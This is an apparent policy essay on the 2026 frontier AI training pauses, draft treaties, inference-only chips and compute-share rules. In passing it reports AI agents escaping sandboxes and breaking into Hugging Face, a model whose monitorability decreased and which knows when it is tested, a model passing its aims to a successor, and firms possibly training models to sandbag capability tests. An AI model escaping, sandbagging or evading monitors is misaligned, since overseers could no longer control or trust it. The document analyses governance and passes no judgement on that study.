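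OpenAI has described its reasons for the pause in different ways. In the August announcement, it cited both the break-in and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In another statement, OpenAI presented the pause as its response to the incident and as proof that it keeps its safety commitments. If both the break-in and the evidence about Astra mattered, it is unclear whether either alone would have been enough, so outsiders can't tell from this episode what would make OpenAI pause again.

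The new monitoring may eventually slow work more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. Evaluations consist entirely of inference, so the same chips can run about a sixth fewer of them (1 − 1/1.2).

The burden on RL training is smaller. A model that learns from everything it writes uses a quarter of its RL compute for writing, according to the operation counts in the first section, so monitoring adds about 5% to RL compute. At that rate, monitoring would take about ten months to displace as much RL training as the two-week halt. The true figure is probably higher than 5%, because chips tend to work less efficiently when a model is writing than when it is learning. Unlike the halt, this burden continues for as long as OpenAI keeps monitoring.

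### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, rather than stopping a run already under way. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* and said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. The company wanted to protect the new model's weights better and improve its alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

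Mathur reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of the dozens it moved earlier. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It is also replacing outside software with its own where it can, which looks sensible because the agents in the Hugging Face incident got out through flaws in another company's software. If Anthropic's systems are much harder to break into by January, the delay will have reduced the risk that someone steals the new model, even if it hardly slows the company's progress.

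Outsiders can't easily verify Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in October, when it filed to go public, that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. A false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes Anthropic delayed something.

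Products kept coming out in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the second. The same critic notes that, by Amodei's account, Anthropic had earlier held Mythos back from February to June, a much longer delay than this one.

### Did the pauses reduce risk?

Nobody can say with confidence whether the 2026 training pauses helped. OpenAI changed its sandboxes, monitoring, alignment training and emergency procedures at about the same time as it paused. No similar company made the same changes without pausing, or paused without making them, so the effect of the pause is hard to separate from the effect of the other changes. Anthropic's delay has not finished yet.

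The most encouraging result comes from a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks, simulated the original environment, instructed the models to develop attacks, and set its safeguards to monitor the runs without intervening. This was close to the situation that had gone wrong in July. But Sol played a smaller part in the break-in than the prototype did, and OpenAI did not report a score for the prototype. OpenAI also credits Astra's good behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed its pretraining. That work must have begun before the two-week pause in RL training.

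Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. In the safety report released with Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's "monitorability has decreased" and that its awareness of being tested limits what the alignment results show. So the model's measured behaviour improved while one of OpenAI's ways of checking that behaviour got weaker.

Comparing the number of incidents before and after the pause could easily mislead. Better monitoring finds incidents that would previously have gone unnoticed, so the number could rise even as the danger fell. The models also changed. Serious problems continued after August. In late September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and the research lab Transluce reported attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce thought the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute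 the attempts to the company.

The pauses were probably too short to have a visible effect on capability. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, two weeks of progress is about half a point and six weeks is about 1.6 points. Those figures assume that all progress stopped, but other research continued at both companies. Lifland's group estimated that Anthropic's six-week pause caused a real delay of only two or three days.

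The rest of the industry didn't wait either. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest RL run. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The 2026 pauses are therefore poor evidence about whether a pause covering every leading company would make AI safer or create a dangerous overhang.

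The 2026 pauses do at least provide evidence that a company can stop frontier training for a safety reason and start it again. OpenAI did this within weeks, despite what it described as great cost and delays to its research. Its pause had a definite task, as the recombinant-DNA moratorium did, and engineers could tell when they had moved a piece of work into a safer environment. It is harder to tell when a model is aligned enough for a company to continue, and OpenAI both set that standard and judged that it had met it.

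### What became of the promises to halt

Senator Sanders (2026) wrote to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 10 August, arguing that their companies had already promised to do what he was asking. He quoted the promises by Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as Meta's 2025 promise to stop developing any model that reached a critical level of risk and that the company could not make safe.

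OpenAI's promise came closest to a real test. The company had promised to halt development if a model reached critical hacking abilities, until it had strong safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out such abilities in Astra. It stopped the Astra work that did not meet its new security rules but let other work continue. On 1 September, it published a post confirming that Astra had reached the critical level and stating that its safeguards were good enough for release.

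OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise, which allowed development to resume once safeguards existed. On a stricter reading, "halt" covered all development of the model from the first day that OpenAI could not rule out the danger. OpenAI confirmed the danger and approved the safeguards at the same time, so it never had to declare that it had a critical model without adequate protection.

OpenAI's newer wording gives it more freedom. The company promises to respond "appropriately" when going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk, which may include slowing or stopping work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. The trigger is now OpenAI's opinion of its own safeguards rather than an ability that testers could look for. This could lead to a pause over a danger the old framework didn't anticipate, but it also makes a broken promise much harder to prove.

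Anthropic had withdrawn its 2023 promise before Sanders quoted it. Axios reports that the company did so in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its safety measures to its models' abilities.

Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In the 2023 version, it promised to define the safeguards for each level of danger before it reached the level below. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its third level of protection without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

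Amodei's remaining assurance is more general. He wrote in his November essay that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Zvi objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how he would find out he was wrong. The assurance includes no test, so an outsider could not tell when Anthropic was supposed to stop.

Sanders had warned that the Senate would act if the companies didn't. On the day OpenAI released Astra, he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and repeated his demand for a pause, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. A law would address a problem that the companies' promises had left open, the risk of one developer pausing to put safety measures in place while its competitors carried on. Anthropic pointed to this risk when it dropped its commitment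 in February.

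## Could a pause hold among rival companies and states?

Anthropic's worry about stopping alone applies to every leading company. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that each can slow only its own work. The companies also face financial pressure to keep going. By The Information's estimate, which the paper cites, Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and the people who finance such deals are betting on fast progress. 80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

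### When does stopping alone make sense?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives an example in which two rival countries each choose whether to pause or develop advanced AI. Each country values survival at 1 and full control of advanced AI at a further 4. If both pause or both develop, they expect to share control equally, which is worth 2 to each. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops and 40% if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The first number in each cell below is country A's payoff.

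| | B pauses | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A develops | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A does better by developing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both develop and each gets 1.0, though each could have had 2.5 if both had paused.

Whether an AI race has this structure depends on how dangerous the two countries think AI is, though people often talk as if every race had it. The next table changes only the risks when one or both countries develop AI.

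| Risk if one develops | Risk if both develop | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival develops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | Develop | Develop |
| 20% | 55% | Develop | Pause |
| 35% | 40% | Pause | Develop |
| 35% | 60% | Pause | Pause |

With risks of 35% and 40%, neither country wants to cheat on a pause, and each needs only to be sure that the other has stopped. With risks of 35% and 60%, a country should stop regardless of what its rival does. With risks of 20% and 55%, each would stop if the other refused to, but would much prefer that the other stopped instead.

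Stopping alone makes sense, then, if it removes a large part of the danger. If the rival alone would create the same 55% risk, a country that stops gets 0.25 and one that races gets 0.55, so stopping gives the rival the lead without reducing the risk. A company with several close competitors is probably closer to this second case.

The leading country may have more room to pause alone. Gan assumes a follower six months behind that gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader pauses, the follower has fewer of those ideas left to use as the gap closes, and it takes 12 months to catch up. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A joint pause of the same length does only slightly better, cutting it to 27%.

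This is a strong case for going first, but it assumes that the danger from both countries ends once either reaches the most advanced AI. If the follower's programme continues until it gets there too, even a 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79%, compared with 7% under the first assumption. The inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and are not estimates.

### What the leaders have said

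President Trump does not accept that the danger is large. After Amodei and others called for a slower pace in September, he said that US law already bans dangerous technologies and the country must keep improving its AI to stay ahead of China, according to the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). He called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy". Given these views, he has little reason to give up a US lead in return for safety.

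China's government has not offered to stop either. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. In September, ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* described the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot as still "turning the crank".

Amodei, who calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, has instead proposed a series of agreements with rival governments. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* lists them from easiest to hardest. Countries would first ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They might then agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest agreement would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The first two are deployment controls, and Amodei thinks they are easier to agree on because a government would give up little of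 its lead by accepting them. They would also barely affect the race.

According to Semafor, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* calls for the United States and China to pause frontier research together temporarily. In Gan's summary, the two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

### A draft treaty

The most detailed text for such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper measures chip clusters against Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip.

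| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site | Banned |
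| Running existing models | Allowed |

The limits are strict enough that training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the computation they allow. Scher and colleagues set them low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same amount of computation.

The limit of 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is meant to stop anyone from secretly exceeding the training limit. At the speed in the first section's example, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But if algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same chips could match that result in about 67 days. The draft therefore also restricts research on more capable general models and on ways around the monitoring. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

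To enforce this, governments would first have to find the chips, using sales records, power consumption, satellite images, informers and surprise inspections. They would then move the chips to monitored data centres, where inspectors would have physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips themselves. To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think enforcing the ban is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

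An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would have to agree on every important decision. Countries that broke the rules or stayed outside could face export controls and sanctions, and eventually action to disrupt their AI projects. The draft sets no end date for the restrictions, which could last decades. They might end once alignment researchers had built up years of successes and agreed that their methods worked, and controls on misuse were strong.

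Some of the technology for monitoring a pause isn't ready. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments don't have to wait for it, because American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the laboratories and read internal messages and work logs. A 1987 agreement set a precedent by letting American and Soviet inspectors onto each other's missile sites. But inspectors who read a laboratory's messages might learn how to build its models, whereas missile inspectors learned where the missiles were.

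### Chips that can't train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, which would rely less on monitoring how people use their chips. Factories would stop making chips capable of training frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Three of the researchers, Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, described the plan in Mint.

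An inference-only chip restricts the operations that training uses to adjust a model's weights. In the most extreme design, the manufacturer builds the weights of one approved model into the circuits. Chips of this kind already exist, but few companies want them because a better model comes out every few months. A pause would make them much more attractive to buyers, since the built-in model would not become outdated so quickly.

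The plan depends on how few companies can make advanced chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them, and it gets its mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. With so few suppliers, governments could even halt chip production.

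Existing chips are harder to deal with. Governments would have to register nearly all of them, check that nobody was training on them and gradually retire them. Fithian told Nautilus that businesses leave long paper trails when they buy equipment this expensive, partly because they want to claim it against tax. He added that anyone cheating would need a lot of chips. By his estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

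Holliday says a pause would last the full ten years only if the United States and China both wanted one, provided that each could verify that the other had paused. This corresponds to the case in the earlier table with risks of 35% and 40%, where a country will stop if it is sure that its rival has. The plan can provide that assurance, but it can't persuade a government to stop if that government thinks the risk is small.

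The plan has two technical weaknesses. First, approved models could still help researchers find better algorithms, which someone might use on a hidden stock of training chips. Second, weights built into a chip can't be changed, so if users found a new jailbreak, the company could add filters around the model but would have to replace the chip to fix the model itself.

### Time to respond to a cheat

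Arms-control experts worry about breakout time, which is how long a country would need to reach a forbidden capability after it decided to cheat. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep breakout time long enough for other countries to react, and *AI breakout time* recommends the same approach for AI. A higher limit on training leaves less time to react, because a country that cheats starts closer to the forbidden capability.

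In Gan's model, this time can shrink even if nobody cheats. Suppose both countries pause with the follower six months behind. If the follower secretly restarts at once, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen model. But compute doubles every six months, which in Gan's model doubles the speed of research every year. After two years of both countries complying, the capability gap is the same, but the follower has far more chips and needs only 5.7 months to close it.

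Inspectors in the model find cheating at random, at a rate m per month. The leader has w months to catch the follower, so the chance of doing so is 1 − e^(−mw). If the leader finds out in time, it restarts and both countries get the racing payoff of 1.0. If it doesn't, the follower gets 3.2. Cheating is no better than the 2.5 from cooperating when

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w.

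In the example, monitoring that makes m discoveries a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 / 27 = 0.056 discoveries a month. Monitoring within that limit can deter cheating only if w is at least 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Discoveries per month needed to deter it | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
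|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperating becomes less valuable than racing, which has a value of 1.0, after month 18.9. The agreement can't hold beyond that point, but Plan A would have to last 60 months.

The date depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until at least month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the date becomes month 10.9. If both countries do the same safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes safer and can last until month 25.5. Closer rivals have less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement between them could work at the original monitoring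 cost.

Two assumptions are especially doubtful. Gan treats the follower's overtaking of the frozen AI model as decisive, but in the same simulation the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after its scheduled restart. The model also assumes that monitoring only has to make cheating not worth the risk. At that level, inspectors catch a cheat in time in only 32% of cases. A government that fears extinction would want far better odds, which would require more expensive monitoring.

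The hardwired pause looks better under this model. Gan's clock runs because compute for research keeps growing. If neither country could add training chips, the follower's catch-up time would stay the same, and the clock would stop unless secret work on algorithms replaced new chips. Ending chip production would also prevent much of the overhang that builds up under an ordinary cap.

### Ending the agreement

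A government may hesitate to sign a treaty it can't leave. Finke looked at earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most instead cover what happens when a country wants to leave early.

Withdrawals from arms control treaties have caused trouble. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many countries still don't recognise its withdrawal. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. START I, between the United States and the Soviet Union, had a 15-year term and allowed either side to withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

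Finke recommends an initial term of five years for an AI treaty. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions developers must meet on rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption before the limits can rise. If the countries couldn't agree on these conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A country could also withdraw with four months' notice. Finke based the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Without such an outsider, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

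This plan is easier to sign than the draft by Scher and colleagues, because no government has to accept a halt that might last for decades. However, it postpones the hardest question, which is what conditions to set after five years. A country that was behind might then insist on stricter conditions to hold the leader back, and companies would lobby for weaker ones. Leaving openly is at least safer than leaving in secret, since the other side can begin to prepare on the same day.

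### Watching training and watching use

Governments can enforce a limit on training more easily than a limit on use, at least against someone determined to evade it, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, concludes that preventing the training of a catastrophically dangerous model would be far less costly than containing it afterwards.

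Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 10 million AI chips, that a frontier training run takes 100,000 of them for five months, and that a finished model runs on eight. The world's chips could support at most 100 such training runs at once, but 1.25 million copies of the model. Suppose also that inspectors find 99.9% of the chips. The 10,000 chips they miss would take more than four years to complete the training run, but could start running 1,250 copies of a finished model today. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly concludes that inspectors would need to monitor virtually every relevant cluster to check whether people use AI for forbidden research.

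A country might delete every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to prove it to a rival. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Barnett calls proving deletion an unsolved problem.

The comparison is less one-sided for ordinary misuse. Most people use frontier models through a few hosting companies, which a government can regulate much as it regulates banks. It can make fraud or hacking harder without finding every chip. Barnett's argument is about models so dangerous that one hidden copy matters, and about states that don't trust each other.

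### Hidden chips and cheaper training

How well a training limit can be enforced depends heavily on where it is set. Finishing a run within a year would take the following hardware, assuming the same chip speed as before. The cost is based on the 2025 price of 16 H100s.

| Size of the run | Chips needed | Groups of 16 | Approximate cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 5 | $2.5 million |
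| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 50 | $25 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 | 500 | $250 million |

A government could easily hide 80 chips. It might not need to put them in one building, because engineers are getting better at distributed training, in which separate clusters work on one model over ordinary internet connections. The draft treaty counts chips that work together as one cluster, so splitting them up this way would be illegal, but no inspector would be watching five sites that each looked small enough to be exempt. The table is based on the generous assumption that splitting up the work wastes nothing.

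Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, having internet providers look for suspicious traffic, or using intelligence agencies to find the sites. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post announcing the paper *How to Catch a GPU*, discusses whether every policy has a point below which training runs are too small to police. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that evasion gets easier as the required number of chips falls, but that enforcement doesn't fundamentally break down at any particular cluster size. It also describes secret factories for frontier chips as infeasible today because of their size and complexity.

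A treaty that limits training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP is much easier to police than one that limits them to 10²⁴, but it lets AI reach a more dangerous level and leaves less time to respond if someone secretly breaks the limit.

Both limits become weaker as training requires less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Inspectors who began with a limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to lower it to a single chip after about two and a half years at the 3-fold rate, or about eight months at the 60-fold rate. A ten-year pause is therefore hardly credible unless it also slows research on algorithms, which is probably the hardest part to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes how a country could develop a method on a small secret cluster, then use it in a large, permitted training run. Inspectors could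 review the large run's training data and methods, but would learn nothing about runs in secret data centres.

Existing models may be a bigger problem for Barnett's argument. In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed letting people keep running the models available then, which they didn't consider catastrophically dangerous. They also warned that if someone trains a model that can substantially automate AI development, governments will have to control inference as well as training. Given how much AI now seems to speed up Anthropic's research, it's no longer obvious that a ban on training would come before such a model.

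Only a few companies still hold those models, so governments could guard them. Governments can't guard open-weight models, which may be on thousands of private machines. If a published model already had a catastrophic ability, a ban on new training wouldn't remove the danger. If it lacked one, the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training would restrict how far anyone could legally improve it, but a country with a few hidden chips could exceed that limit.

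### Who would gain power

A pause might protect the companies that are already ahead. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told the L.A. Times that Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to encourage regulation and control what it looks like, which could let them prevent competition. Under the hardwired pause, factories would build only a few approved models into the world's chips, so a newcomer could not enter the market by training a better one. Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that this pause could turn developers into "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulate them.

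Companies that arranged a slowdown among themselves would also risk breaking antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. AP reports that Altman has said OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. A company can take its own precautions and host outside evaluators without one, but a joint limit on training is legally riskier. If a government set the limit instead, the companies would be obeying the law rather than colluding. The government could also cap their prices or require them to license their models, so that the leaders couldn't sell their existing models on whatever terms they liked during a pause.

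The more serious worry is about governments. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. The draft treaty gives some reason for concern because it involves tracking researchers as well as chips, and it gives the United States and China a veto over all important decisions. Countries that refused to join would lose the right to own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence.

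Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous. They think that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people could end up with unrivalled power. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear sites, restrict some nuclear research and control exports. They suggest narrow legal powers, joint control by several countries and public reporting as safeguards.

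Their reply is most persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who doubts that would be accepting actual surveillance to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. The amount of surveillance also depends on the design. Checking a few hundred large data centres would barely affect private life, while checking every computer with a powerful graphics chip would be very intrusive. Scher and colleagues oppose monitoring consumer computers, and give avoiding such monitoring as one reason to restrict research before cheaper training makes these computers dangerous.

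## Can limits on training and controls on deployment be combined?

A government can limit both training and use, and most of the detailed American proposals of 2026 do some of each. In the table, a training pause means one that the leading companies and countries obey, and deployment controls cover a developer's internal use of its models as well as its products.

| Danger | Training pause | Deployment controls | Both |
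|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Little help | Much help with hosted models | Much help, and more time for defenders |
| Accidents by deployed agents | Little help | Much help | Much help |
| Escape during development | Some help | Much help while the barriers hold | More help than either alone |
| Theft of weights | Some help | Little help | Some help |
| Spread through open-weight models | Much help with future models, none with published ones | Some help before publication, little after | Published models remain |
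| Runaway automated AI research | Some help | Some help | Much help |
| Concentrated power | May make it worse | Could go either way | May make it worse |

Customers keep their existing models during a training pause, so fraud continues and badly supervised agents go on making mistakes. Identity checks, permissions and monitoring directly reduce both. Adding a pause gives defenders more time to prepare before attackers get a better model, and businesses more time to learn how to supervise the agents they have.

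A pause prevents escapes during new training runs but not during tests of finished models, and OpenAI's agents escaped during both. Isolation and monitoring protect against both kinds of escape, as long as the barriers are strong enough to contain the model. Adding a pause gives engineers time to rebuild the barriers before anyone trains a model that might get past the old ones.

People who steal a model's weights will ignore rules on its use. A pause leaves them fewer and less capable models to steal, but it doesn't secure the weights that already exist, so preventing theft depends mostly on better security. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, suggests that Congress could make companies secure their weights before they train anything more powerful. This would tie the limit on training to a specific task, and he expects it to appeal to both parties.

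A worldwide pause would stop anyone from training and then publishing a more capable open-weight model, and deployment controls could forbid publication. Neither can recall a model already on thousands of private machines.

Combining limits on training with controls on deployment helps most with automated research. AI systems can still look for better algorithms in small experiments when training runs are capped, and people can still start a bigger run if only that research is banned.

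Combining limits on training with controls on deployment helps least with concentrated power. A pause protects whichever companies are ahead, and staged release gives the best models to the developer and a few approved customers. Deployment controls could spread power if they stopped a developer from using a model that nobody else had. But a government that can veto both training and use has more control over the industry than one that can veto only one of them, so protection against concentrated power would have to come from courts, public reporting and competition law.

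### Dividing up a company's chips

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, gives the US government four options. The simplest is a temporary halt, in which companies would have to use all their compute for inference for outside customers. They could keep earning money but could not train models or run experiments. The group thinks the government could impose this with almost no preparation. Companies might still stockpile data for later training, and their staff could keep finding more efficient ways to run models, so the group treats the halt as a stopgap.

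Training could then resume with minimum shares of compute reserved for two uses, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety work. That would leave at most 5% for everything meant to make models more capable, including training, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

Auditors would struggle to separate safety research from capability research, because a lot of work is both. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results of all work in the safety share, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be paying for research that benefits its rivals. But if companies had to publish too much, they would keep their production code out of safety experiments, which would make the results less useful. The group suggests starting with a 5% share and raising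 it once the arrangement works.

Suppose a company has a million chips and now uses 600,000 for research and training. In the formula Tadepalli uses, the speed of software progress is proportional to R&D compute raised to the power of 0.45. If research labour stays the same, different shares of chips for R&D would have roughly these effects on that speed.

| Situation | Chips in effect working on capability | Speed of software progress |
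|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 600,000 | 100% |
| Full compliance | 50,000 | 33% |
| Safety work also helps capability as much as another 5% of compute would | 100,000 | 45% |
| The same, and the company disguises another 10% as customer use | 200,000 | 61% |

The third row uses the group's own assumption about how much safety work would help capability. Progress would probably be slower than the table shows, because the AI systems that do research run on the same chips, so fewer of them could run. Large training runs would be slowed most. Based on Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, a run of that size would take eight to twelve months on 50,000 chips and leave none for experiments.

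The group expects companies to try the evasion in the last row. A friendly outside firm could buy inference, use it to generate training data, and send the data back to the developer. A developer could also train on its customers' conversations. The group would forbid both and give auditors employee-level access to check that the customers are genuine. If regulators set the shares by measured capability, a company might train its models to do badly on the tests. Auditors could look for this by fine-tuning the models on research tasks and having AI systems search the company's records.

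A fixed share also becomes less restrictive as a company buys more chips. If the company's total doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, 5% of that total would again reach 600,000 chips in under two years. Regulators would therefore have to keep raising the minimum shares. The group admits that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when extra time is least valuable.

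### Safety cases before further progress

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. The option that the AI Futures Project considers best in the long run would have outside assessors use safety cases to estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The government would cap this risk, perhaps at 1% a month.

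That figure comes from an example in which a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and regulation cuts this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, their combined risk would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. Over 36 months it would be 66%, so keeping it near 40% would require a monthly limit of about 0.5%. The group acknowledges that even 1% is enormous, since US regulators allow aircraft a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

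Under a risk limit, companies can get credit for precautions that compute shares don't account for. A company could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing a model it caught trying to pass its own aims on to its successor, or by choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay on the same group's blog, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on their own judgement while companies pressed them to approve. Dangerous work might then continue with official approval. Westover adds that blocking dangerous models doesn't stop thieves from stealing a company's algorithms, and that a rule that applies only when models are close to being dangerous may come too late.

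The August post had already conceded some of this, warning that companies would pressure the assessors and that a hostile government could use subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. It recommended safety cases only after more preparation. Both essays therefore consider safety cases a poor place to start, and differ mainly on whether they are a sensible goal.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

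In September, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was starting to speed up its own development and because agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

He wanted evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's, to check safety practices, report incidents and examine training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this first step immediately. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help because some of this coordination is legally difficult. The third step would be coordination with authoritarian governments.

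In November, Amodei added five principles for legislation. Mathur gives the details, as does Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

| Principle | What the law would require | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess a frontier model before training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents | Training and internal use |
| Testing and auditing | An agency or licensed firm tests models, and regulators can block those with unacceptable risks | Training, internal use and release |
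| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside the company check that safety practices work | Nothing directly |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A much stronger model waits 60 to 90 days before it helps to build its successors | Internal use |
| Pacing the frontier | An agency blocks models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards | Training and deployment |

Parekh points out that the power to block training brings the plan close to requiring a licence to train, because an agency could stop a run even without an imminent danger. Amodei had also considered limiting the compute companies use for capability research, but now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making their models safer.

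Those thresholds need a reliable measure, and nobody has one yet. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, makes this objection in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, and notes that Amodei concedes the measures are still in development. OpenAI's perplexity limit doesn't solve this either, because companies can't yet compare their scores.

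### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

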